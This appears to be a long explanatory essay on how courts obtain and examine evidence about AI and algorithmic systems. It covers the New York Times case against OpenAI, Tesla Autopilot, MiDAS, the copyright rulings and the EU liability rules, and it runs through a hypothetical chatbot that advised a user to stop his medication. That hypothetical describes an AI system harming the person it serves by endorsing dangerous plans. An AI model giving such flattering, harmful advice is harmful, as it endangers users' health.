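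In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for concealing what it could do. They say an OpenAI witness, questioned again in April, revealed that the company had already built tools to search for their articles and had a separate set of 78 million anonymised conversations. For two years OpenAI had told them and the court that it couldn't readily run such searches. The public version of the motion blacks out much of the testimony, so outsiders can't check what the witness said. OpenAI had told the court that the 78 million conversations came from the same pool as the 20 million. It replied to the motion that it would keep defending its users' privacy, according to the Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*.

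### What the logs and tests found

OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked for summary judgment on September 4, 2026. According to OpenAI's brief, as reported in PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the company's expert found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, and the publishers' experts found similar rates.

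The publishers say OpenAI spoiled the sample by replacing more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They say this left out too many of the conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. But even if the missing conversations had contained copying at ten times the usual rate, the total would have risen only from 24 to a little over 40. The publishers have a better argument about the billions of conversations that they say OpenAI deleted and nobody can now sample.

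Tests can show whether copying is possible, and logs show how often it happens. According to OpenAI's brief, the publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts to its models, including some that were not public, and got back parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles at issue. For those articles, the brief puts the average amount returned at less than 4.4% of the text. The case has therefore reached level 3, with independent tests on a scale that few plaintiffs could pay for. The judge hasn't made any findings.

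*Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the US government had taken OpenAI's side. The parties were still waiting for a ruling at the start of November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The publishers have held back their claims about copying in ChatGPT's answers until the court decides whether to punish OpenAI.

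### What happens while a case waits

In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026), the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that such delays help decide the result. He counts more than 1,300 entries in the Times case's court file. In the first months of 2026 the file grew from 1,082 entries to 1,266, mostly through disputes like those above, while the annualised revenue of the AI developer Anthropic rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. A judge who might have ruled against training on copyrighted text in 2023 would now be ruling against an industry that investors and other businesses depend on. Since good lawyers can defend either answer, Wilf-Townsend expects judges to choose the one that does less economic damage.

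This is a prediction about how judges think, and a win for the Times would count against it. A judge can also find that a company broke the law and order it to pay without shutting anything down, so the argument is weaker in the case of Marsh, who wants Tarnwick to compensate him and perhaps retrain one model. Wilf-Townsend himself points out that delay can also discourage the use of AI, because a hospital that doesn't know whether it would be liable for an AI system's mistakes may decide not to use one. He suggests that lawmakers rely more on regulators, clear rules and independent auditors, and that judges wait less for further evidence when a question is urgent. But judges who wait less will decide more cases without learning what the system did.

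Delay harms Marsh mainly because evidence is lost in the meantime. Within months, Tarnwick may replace the model that advised Marsh, whereas copies of the Times's articles will still exist in ten years.

### What an expert needs to test a model later

Marsh's expert first needs the exact version of the model. Companies often update a chatbot without changing its name, so "the Tarnwick assistant, in March" may refer to three different models. The expert also needs the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the company puts before each conversation. One sentence in it, such as "don't contradict the user's stated plans", could account for the bad advice. The expert needs the settings too, especially temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. If the product used safety filters, a memory of earlier chats or a web search, the expert needs those as they were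 at the time.

With all of this and the full log, the expert can replay Marsh's conversation up to the message before the first bad reply and have the model generate 500 replies. If 40 of them endorse stopping the medication, the chance of such a reply was about 8%. The expert could then remove a sentence from the system prompt and repeat the test to see whether the figure falls.

The expert has to repeat the tests because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 9% of conversations, someone who tries it 20 times has a 15% chance of seeing nothing wrong. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, the expert needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ten good answers in a company's courtroom demonstration would therefore prove very little.

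None of this testing is possible if the model no longer exists. Suppose its successor gives the dangerous advice in only 1% of trials. Marsh will say that Tarnwick fixed the problem, Tarnwick will say that the old model was just as good, and testing the new model can't show who is right. Old logs show what the retired model said, but not what it would have said with a different system prompt. Tarnwick's own test results from the time would help, if it kept them and they covered medication.

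Storing a model is cheap, because even one with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running it again may be expensive, because it needs many specialised chips and compatible software. A judge who orders a company to keep a model should therefore also order the company to keep the code and settings needed to run it.

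Companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Marsh's lawyer should write to Tarnwick at once, naming the dates of the conversations and listing each item the expert will need. If Tarnwick then loses something irreplaceable through carelessness, the judge can take steps to repair the harm to Marsh's case. But under the federal rules, Tarnwick must have meant to deprive Marsh of lost electronic evidence before the judge can tell the jury to assume it was unfavourable to Tarnwick. A company that retires its models on a fixed schedule will say that it didn't mean to, but this is harder to believe if it had already received the lawyer's letter.

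### A test for judges, worked on a hiring case

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for disputes over access. It could apply, for example, to a 52-year-old woman rejected by an employer's screening software. A survey suggests the software passes 20% of applicants under 40 and only 10% of those over 40. The employer says it was just applying sensible business criteria.

The judge first asks whether the applicant could prove her claim with the evidence she has, and whether she could prove it with everything the employer has. The test continues only if she couldn't prove it with her own evidence but could with the employer's. This case meets that condition, because a rejection letter and a survey aren't enough, while the employer's software and the job applications would show whether the software treats older people worse.

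In the second part, the judge works out the least access that would let her reproduce the imbalance. That might mean running the software with the employer's settings on 2,000 anonymised applications. The judge compares the benefit of this access with its risk, and then does the same for whatever she has asked for. The benefit is what it would cost her to get equivalent access by herself. The risk is the harm a leak would do to the employer or its supplier, multiplied by the chance of a leak. Her request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as that of the minimum. With invented figures:

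| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum: run the software on 2,000 applications | $200,000 | $20,000 | 10 |
| Minimum plus records of who got interviews | $300,000 | $25,000 | 12 |
| Minimum plus all personnel files | $230,000 | $80,000 | 2.9 |
| Minimum plus the model's weights | $5,200,000 | $270,000 | 19 |

She would get the interview records but not the personnel files, which seems right. In the third part, the employer can offer an alternative that would serve her purpose equally well. It might propose that a neutral expert submit 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the date of birth. If the software marks people down for long careers rather than for their birth dates, this test will find no difference even though older applicants still lose out, so the judge should insist that the expert also run real applications. An employer that wants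 to keep everything secret can instead let the jury assume that the withheld evidence would have hurt its case.

The last row of the table shows a flaw in the test. The researchers expect requests for weights to fail, but they define the benefit of access as what it would cost to replicate. Weights are very expensive to replicate, so they can score well even if they add nothing to her proof. A better measure would be how much the access improves her chance of resolving the disputed question, though that is harder to express in dollars. Most of the risk figures would also come from the company that wants to refuse access. And the test would not help plaintiffs whose complaints fail before discovery begins, as happens under *Iqbal* to many people who lack inside information.

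Even so, the question in the second part is useful. A judge who asks what it would take to reproduce the harm will usually identify a test of the system, and then has a reason to refuse requests that wouldn't help with that test.

### Court experts and protective orders

Federal judges can appoint their own expert, whom both sides may question and normally pay for, but they rarely do. A neutral expert could run one test on Tarnwick's model under conditions both sides had agreed to in advance. This would save Marsh from having to match Tarnwick's spending and reduce suspicion about who was paying for the science. In the Times case, OpenAI says the plaintiffs withdrew a study in October 2026 after it emerged that their own lawyers had helped fund it.

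The main objection to a court-appointed expert is that a jury may treat that person as the final authority. If the expert designs a poor test, the side it hurts will struggle to convince the jury that the result is wrong. Experts who understand large models and have no ties to an AI company are also scarce, so they are hard to replace. In the MiDAS litigation, the plaintiffs lost their independent expert because they had listed him as a rebuttal witness, but his report dealt with their own main case.

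A protective order lets the other side's lawyers and experts see secret material on condition that they use it only for the lawsuit. This resolves most objections about trade secrets, since Tarnwick's competitors would learn nothing. But a company can use the terms to make access worthless, as Cybergenetics tried to do with its surveillance and insurance requirements.

Even a fair protective order keeps the public from learning what the experts found, and the next plaintiff has to start again. Such an order covered FST's code until 2017, when a judge lifted it at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. Anyone could then examine the program. Judges could do something similar for AI systems by keeping the weights secret and publishing the test results.

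### Europe's rules on disclosure

The European Union has tried to address this problem with its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. If Marsh lived in Lyon and Tarnwick released his version of the chatbot after that date, Marsh would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The court could then order Tarnwick to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what was necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets.

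If Tarnwick refused, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. It would do the same if Marsh showed that the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it had obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If Marsh still faced excessive difficulty in proving his case after Tarnwick had disclosed its evidence, particularly because of the technology's complexity, the court could presume a defect if he showed that one was likely. It could also presume that the defect had caused his injury if he showed that this was likely. Tarnwick could rebut any of these presumptions.

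A European company that hides its test results therefore risks losing on the issue those results would have settled. In an American court, Marsh would normally have to win a motion to compel and then ask for sanctions. European courts will still have to work out what counts as "plausible" or as "excessive difficulties", and many of their judges have little experience ordering companies to disclose large amounts of data. Companies also object that a presumption can make them pay for harm they didn't cause. Tarnwick might find it nearly as hard to disprove that its chatbot influenced Marsh as Marsh would to prove it.

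Each member state has to write these rules into its own law by December 9, 2026. An injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so they need to check whether the country concerned has done so. If it hasn't, its courts will apply the old rules, interpreting them in line with the directive as far as they can.

The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bring claims based on a company's fault, including some discrimination claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no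 prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. A 52-year-old rejected by a European employer's software will have to rely on discrimination law to find out why.

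## Cases in which a court did examine the system

In a few cases, judges or jurors have seen how a system behaved, or had to work out how it functions before they could apply the law. One of the most detailed American examinations involved a car.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

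Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon settled with McGee and sued Tesla for defective design and failure to warn. Much of what the car did is undisputed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but did not brake or sound an alert about them. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's limit of 45 miles an hour but left other parts of Autopilot running.

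To see these last seconds in detail, the plaintiffs wanted the "collision snapshot", a package of camera and sensor data that a Tesla sends to the company after a crash. According to the same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), they asked for it from May 2023 onwards, and Tesla answered that it had never received one. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker known as greentheonly opened a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory and, within minutes, found key data marked for deletion and proof that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

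Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along and blamed a clumsy search. Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that the company had withheld it on purpose, but made Tesla pay what the recovery had cost. (A finding of "willful" violations that is sometimes attributed to this case comes from a separate suit over a 2021 crash, described in Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for 'willful' and 'deliberate' violations in fatal crash lawsuit*.)

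The jury watched an annotated video that the hacker made from the data. It shows the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, and planning a path straight through the parked Chevrolet. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that an attentive driver would have had time to stop, and the plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed the car failing to warn its driver that the road was ending.

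At 62 miles an hour a car travels about 91 feet a second, so it covers 170 feet in less than two seconds. Hard braking from that speed takes roughly 140 to 160 feet. If the car had braked the moment it detected the Chevrolet, it might have stopped just in time, but an alert then would probably have been too late for a driver groping for his phone. The plaintiffs also said the radar had picked up the Chevrolet from more than 350 feet, which would have left nearly four seconds.

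Tesla (2025) said in its motion to overturn the verdict that the car had detected these hazards in "shadow mode". In this mode, software collects data for developing future features but can't brake or steer. If that is right, the video shows what the sensors could detect, but not that the braking software received a warning and failed to act on it.

### What the experts disagreed about

The plaintiffs argued that the design was flawed because Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't meant for and let drivers stop paying attention, and because the car didn't brake. Their engineering expert, Alan Moore, relied heavily on the car's logs. When a driver ignores repeated warnings, the car records a "strikeout" and disables Autopilot for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again, and on average he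 had Autopilot back within two and a half minutes.

Moore argued that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla replied that earlier suspensions would have changed the timing of later ones, so nobody could know whether McGee would have been locked out that day. Bloom called this argument persuasive but left it to the jury, because expert testimony must be reliable but need not be certain. Moore also thought the threat of a week without Autopilot would have made McGee more careful. He based this on undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, which he called an empirical study. Bloom doubted the label but allowed the opinion, and noted that Tesla had since adopted its own suspension policy. Tesla presumably has much better evidence, since it could compare how often drivers struck out before and after that change.

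The simpler argument was that Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee activate it on a two-lane country road. Moore said at least two other manufacturers had restricted where their systems worked. Tesla counted more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019 and said only one, a Cadillac, had such a restriction. It also said no car sold that year would have stopped in McGee's situation.

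That last point is a good answer to the claim about braking, since Florida law requires jurors to consider the state of the art when the product was made. It doesn't answer the claim about roads, because McGee couldn't have relied on Autopilot if the car had refused to run it there. But he might have reached for his phone anyway, as Moore and the plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, both conceded.

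In August 2025 the jury took less than a day to find Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Jurors don't give reasons, but Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that they accepted the arguments about roads and attention, which is plausible. Someone familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a significant effect on the verdict too, so some of the $200 million may reflect what jurors thought of Tesla's conduct after the crash.

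The case could easily have settled without a public trial. Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*. The plaintiffs told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had refused a large confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what had happened. The jury could also have reached a different verdict. In an earlier trial over a fatal crash, jurors decided that Autopilot was not to blame (Fortune, 2023).

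Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla in a brief described in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's compensatory share. The limit would cut the total from $243 million to about $172 million. NetChoice, a technology trade group, and other business groups argue that the jury judged a 2019 car by today's standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

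### Government systems that have to give reasons

Plaintiffs who sue a public body can make a due process argument, which Angulo could not. The Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process, which usually means giving reasons and a fair chance to dispute them. A public job or a welfare benefit can count as property. So a plaintiff may win by showing that nobody could check the decision, without proving that it was wrong.

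Teachers in Houston used this argument against EVAAS, a program by the company SAS that estimates how much each teacher has raised pupils' test scores. The school district used the estimates to help decide which teachers to dismiss, but SAS kept the calculations secret, and the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith sent the due process claim to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their own scores. Even a known error was hard to correct, because rerunning the analysis for one teacher could change everyone else's result.

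Smith never decided whether the scores were accurate. He rejected the teachers' claim that using EVAAS was irrational, because a public employer may use an imperfect measure. The two sides settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state replaced their judgment with an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The litigation revealed that the software left out some effects of diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy, giving hundreds of people the wrong number of hours. The FST audit had found a similar gap between a program's description and its code. But a state judge struck the Arkansas system down in 2018 because officials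 hadn't properly told the public about the change before adopting it, a failure that would have invalidated even a correctly coded algorithm.

Michigan's MiDAS system shows how a simple calculation can produce false accusations on a large scale. From 2013 to 2015, it searched for people who had claimed unemployment benefits while working. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread that pay evenly over all 13 weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, MiDAS could calculate that she had earned $500 every week, including the weeks when she was out of work. It would then send her questions, often through an online account she no longer checked, and could treat her silence as fraud. The penalty could be four times the benefits she had received.

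The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that about 93% were wrong. This is probably the clearest error rate in any of these cases, and it came from the agency rather than a court. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 only that the victims could seek damages under the state constitution if their allegations were true. The state settled for $20 million.

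Marsh can't use any of this against Tarnwick, because due process binds governments, not private companies. He would have a better chance if a public hospital had used the chatbot to decide whether to keep paying for his medication.

### Pirated books and lawful training

In copyright cases, judges sometimes have to describe a model because the legal test depends on what the copying was for. American law allows "fair use" of protected works, and judges decide whether a use is fair partly by asking whether it serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. To answer these questions about a language model, they need some account of what happens to a book during training.

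Judge William Alsup described how Claude was trained in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), a suit by three authors. Anthropic copied books from a central library, cleaned up the text, broke it into tokens (words or parts of words) and used it to adjust the model until it could predict what came next. Alsup held that this was fair use. The authors also said that Claude had memorised their books almost word for word, and Alsup wrote that his order "takes for granted" that it had. He could assume this because the authors didn't claim that Claude had given copies to users. The order is therefore not evidence that Claude memorised anything, although it is easy to quote as if it were.

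Anthropic lost on the separate question of its pirated books. Before it started buying and scanning printed books, it had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites and kept them in its library. Alsup held that a company couldn't excuse a permanent collection of stolen books by later training on some of them. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work deliberately infringed, and the case came to cover about 482,000 works, so Anthropic could in theory have owed more than $70 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work.

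Anthropic settled over downloading and keeping pirated copies, and it would have faced the same claim if it had never trained a model on them. The decisive evidence was a record of what it had downloaded. In May 2026 Wilf-Townsend described Alsup's decision as the only copyright ruling to have led to major liability for an AI company, and stressed how narrow its legal theory was.

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* with test results in evidence. Experts had used prompts designed to make Meta's Llama models repeat the 13 plaintiffs' books, and got no more than about 50 words from any book. Chhabria therefore rejected the argument that people could read the books through Llama instead of buying them.

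Chhabria thought another argument was much stronger. A model trained on novels can write endless new ones, which may reduce sales of the originals even if it never copies a sentence. But the authors had presented almost no evidence of this, so they lost, and Chhabria warned that his ruling didn't make Meta's training lawful in general. He also criticised Alsup for comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write, because schoolchildren can't flood the market with competing books. The two judges largely agreed about what training does to a text but disagreed about its economic effects, and neither had good data on those effects.

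### Whether a model contains a copy

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model contains the works it was trained on, and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency dropped its main claim during the trial because it couldn't show that Stability had trained Stable Diffusion in Britain. It still relied on a rule against importing an "infringing copy", arguing that the model was one because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith heard technical experts and rejected this argument. She held that the model's weights record patterns learned from pictures but do not store the pictures, and that something that has never contained a copy can't be an infringing copy. Getty had not based its case on the claim that the weights stored its photographs.

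Smith found that some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with distorted Getty or iStock watermarks. That infringed Getty's trade marks, but she called the infringement historic and extremely limited. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT produced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models hold no particular texts, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole, and that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. The Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were in the model's parameters and that this counted as copying, even if they existed there only as probabilities. German law allows copying texts to analyse them,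 but the judges held that this exception doesn't cover a model that keeps the texts.

The Munich judges inferred the model's contents from its output, and some arithmetic supports that inference. If a lyric has 200 words and the model picks the right next word 95% of the time, a remarkably high rate for guessing, it would reproduce the whole lyric about once in 28,500 attempts. At 99.9%, it would succeed 82% of the time. When a model recites a long lyric after a simple request, without looking it up online, the only realistic explanation is that training fixed that sequence in its weights.

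Similar arithmetic supports Smith. The first versions of Stable Diffusion had roughly a billion parameters, which take up about two gigabytes at two bytes each, and were trained on more than two billion pictures. That leaves less than one byte for each picture, so the model can't have stored most of them.

The two results are technically compatible. Song lyrics appear on hundreds of websites, so they recur often in training data, while a typical stock photograph may appear only a few times. Whether a work is memorised depends on the work and the model, and neither court had to decide how many works either model had memorised. The rulings do conflict on the law. The Munich court treated probabilities that reliably regenerate a text as a copy, while Smith's reasoning leaves little room for a copy that exists only in that form.

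### The social media verdicts of March 2026

Two juries found against Meta on consecutive days. In the first case, New Mexico accused the company of telling the public that Instagram and Facebook were safe when adults were using them to prey on children. State investigators had tested the platforms without needing Meta's help, by setting up accounts posing as children and recording what strangers sent them and how Meta responded. On March 24 the jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking consumer protection law, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the award implies at least 75,000 violations. In a second phase, due to start in May, a judge was to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance and had to do more.

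The next day a Los Angeles jury ruled for a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that her lawyers attacked endless scrolling, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters, and compared the result to a "digital casino". Jurors also saw internal records, including a document in which Meta staff had written that to win with teenagers the company had to bring them in as "tweens", although Instagram's minimum age is 13.

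The jurors found separately that each company had designed its service negligently and that each had failed to warn users. They set compensatory damages at $3 million, 70% of it against Meta, and found that both companies had acted with malice, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026). The malice finding allowed punitive damages, which the Lanier Law Firm's *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*, a statement by the plaintiff's lawyers, puts at $2.1 million for Meta and $900,000 for YouTube. In total, Meta owes $4.2 million and Google, YouTube's owner, owes $1.8 million.

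Judge Carolyn Kuhl had limited this case to negligence, so the trial was mainly about what the companies knew and how they behaved. The jury could find Meta negligent without learning how Instagram's algorithm ranks posts, and the verdict did not establish which feature did the most harm.

On June 9 Kuhl rejected Meta's argument that Section 230 voided the verdict, along with a First Amendment argument (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). She found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content" on it (quoted in The American Bazaar, 2026), and noted that she had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. She also refused a new trial (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026).

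Telling jurors to ignore content keeps the verdict within the law, but it doesn't help them work out how much of a teenager's six-hour session was due to autoplay and how much to the videos. Kuhl didn't have to resolve this either, because on a motion to throw out a verdict a judge decides only whether the evidence could support the jury's answer. Google has said it will appeal, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026), so the question is likely to come up again on appeal.

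### What got these systems into evidence

| Case | Main evidence about the system | Level | What made it available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides | crash data, logs, rival experts | 4 | police had kept the car's computers |
| Houston teachers | failed attempt to reproduce scores | 2 | due process |
| Arkansas home care | testimony about coding errors | 2 | due process and rules on public notice |
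| MiDAS | allegations; the state's own review outside court | 1 | a damages claim under the state constitution |
| Bartz | download records, account of training | 2 | fair use test |
| Kadrey | attempts to extract books | 3 | fair use test |
| Getty | expert evidence at trial | 4 | legal meaning of "copy" |
| GEMA | lyrics produced by ChatGPT | 4 | anyone could send the prompts |
| New Mexico | decoy accounts, internal documents | 4 | a state's power to investigate |
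| Los Angeles | internal documents, testimony | 4 | discovery in a large group of cases |

In several of these cases, the best evidence was already outside the defendant's control. The Highway Patrol had the Tesla's computers, GEMA needed only a ChatGPT account, and New Mexico's investigators needed only Instagram accounts. Meta and Stability had published the weights of their models, so in principle an expert could test them without the companies' permission. Marsh is in a worse position because Tarnwick has never released its model.

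Money also helped. Getty, GEMA and New Mexico could pay for their own cases, the Houston teachers had a union, and the Los Angeles lawyers could spread their costs over thousands of similar claims. The Arkansas lawyers came from a legal aid office. They succeeded partly because a court could understand the main problem without expensive tests: the state had replaced nurses with a formula and had not properly announced the change.

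A court may not examine a technology closely even when the legal test depends on how it works. Alsup could assume that Claude had memorised the authors' books because his answer would have been the same if it hadn't. Smith needed to know whether Stable Diffusion contained copies, but Getty gave her little reason to look for individual ones.

### Whether the courts got the technology right

Smith's conclusion is right for nearly every picture, but not for all of them. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and had the model generate 500 images from each one's caption. In the resulting 175 million images, they found near-identical copies of 109 of the training pictures. That is a tiny share, even though the researchers had chosen the pictures most likely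 to be memorised. Still, the copies contradict the idea that the model stores no pictures.

Chhabria's finding about Llama has the same limit. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) calculated how likely several models were to continue passages from books word for word. It found that Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's larger models, had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. For a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first plaintiff named in the case, the figure was 0.13%. The court was right about the books in the case, but its ruling doesn't prove that Llama doesn't memorise books.

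The Munich court's reasoning was sound for nine famous songs, but it does not show that ChatGPT contains every lyric it was trained on. To find out whether it contains the lyrics of an obscure song, someone would have to run the prompts again for that song.

These studies also suggest that a photographer whose picture was among the 109 could bring a better copyright case, by showing a judge the original next to the model's version and asking whether the weights contained it. Getty never asked Smith that about any of its own photographs.

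## When the threat of damages rewards a safer system

The verdict against Tesla over a 2019 crash could make later cars safer, depending on how much Tesla and its competitors expect to pay for future crashes and whether a better design would reduce that amount. The argument for deterrence is that a company that has to pay for the injuries it causes will try to prevent them, as long as prevention costs less than paying for the injuries.

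### One developer's bill

Suppose a chatbot causes 10 serious injuries a year, and each costs $5 million in medical care, lost earnings and suffering. Safety work costing $20 million a year would cut the number to two. The work prevents $40 million of harm a year, so it is worth doing.

If every victim collects in full, the developer will spend $20 million on a safer system, because doing so cuts the damages it pays from $50 million to $10 million. But many victims never learn that the chatbot was at fault, or can't afford a lawyer. If victims collect for only 20% of injuries, the safer system cuts damages from $10 million to $2 million, and the developer won't spend $20 million to save $8 million.

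Settlements can remove the incentive altogether if the developer pays the same amount whatever the design, and something close to this could easily happen. Suppose 300 users a year come to serious harm after long conversations with the chatbot, and nearly all of them would have come to harm anyway. If nobody can tell which 10 the chatbot injured, the developer might pay all 300 of them $50,000 each to drop their claims. That comes to $15 million a year, which is more than it paid when a fifth of victims collected. But the safety work would only reduce the number of claims to 292, saving the developer $400,000.

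Suppose courts examine how careful the developer was, excuse the developer if it did the safety work, and let half the victims collect if it didn't. This is roughly how negligence law operates. Skipping the work would cost the developer $25 million in damages, more than the $20 million the work costs, so the developer does it. The two people the chatbot still injures each year get nothing. But the incentive would be weaker if the developer had to pay regardless of care and half the victims collected, because the work would then save only the $20 million it costs.

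The size of a developer's liability bill matters less than how much the bill falls when its system gets safer. For the bill to fall, someone such as a jury, an expert in discovery, or an insurer setting a premium has to find out how safe the system is, or at least which injuries it caused. They also have to examine the right thing. If courts excused every developer that displayed a warning, developers would add one for a few thousand dollars and skip other safety work.

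### How a few trials can price many settlements

Few cases reach trial, but lawyers base settlements on what they expect would happen there, so courts may not need to examine the system in every case. Suppose one trial examines the chatbot carefully and convinces both sides that a victim would have a 60% chance of winning $5 million over the old version and a 10% chance over the safer one. Later claims would settle for about $3 million and $500,000 respectively. The developer would pay $30 million for ten injuries from the old version, or $1 million for two from the safer one. The $20 million of safety work would therefore save $29 million in settlements, even if no other case reached a jury.

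Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, went further in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). He said no case has to happen at all if companies are sure enough that they would lose. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, thought ten cases would be much better than one, since some victims never sue and juries vary. Weil agreed that a few would help.

The threat of damages rewards a safer system only if the trial reveals something about the design. Wilf-Townsend notes that the 2026 verdicts against Meta and Google could influence thousands of similar claims. But the Los Angeles jury didn't say which feature caused the harm, so Meta can't work out from the verdict how much it would save by removing autoplay. A verdict like that may raise the price of every claim, whatever the design. Other lawyers also need access to the evidence, and their clients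 need to have used the same version in a similar way.

The cases that reach trial should also be typical, but a company has good reason to prevent that. Tarnwick can read its own logs, settle with the forty users whose conversations look worst, and go to trial against the one whose log is ambiguous. The verdict will then make its model look safer than it is. Judges who manage large groups of cases can limit this by helping to choose which ones are tried first.

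A ruling can also affect companies whose systems the court never considered. Solow-Niederman gives the example of *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a copyright case about training a legal search engine on short summaries of court rulings. The case began more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. She warned that a ruling against Ross might lead chatbot developers to settle or give up on a product, even though their data and purposes differed from Ross's.

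### Punitive damages for harm that nobody collects

When some victims never collect, a court can raise the awards of those who do. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* that a defendant should ordinarily pay punitive damages only if it had a significant chance of escaping liability. In the example, one victim in five collects, so each award should be five times the harm, or $5 million in compensation plus $20 million in punitive damages. The developer then expects to pay $50 million a year without the safety work and $10 million with it, the same as if every victim had collected compensation alone.

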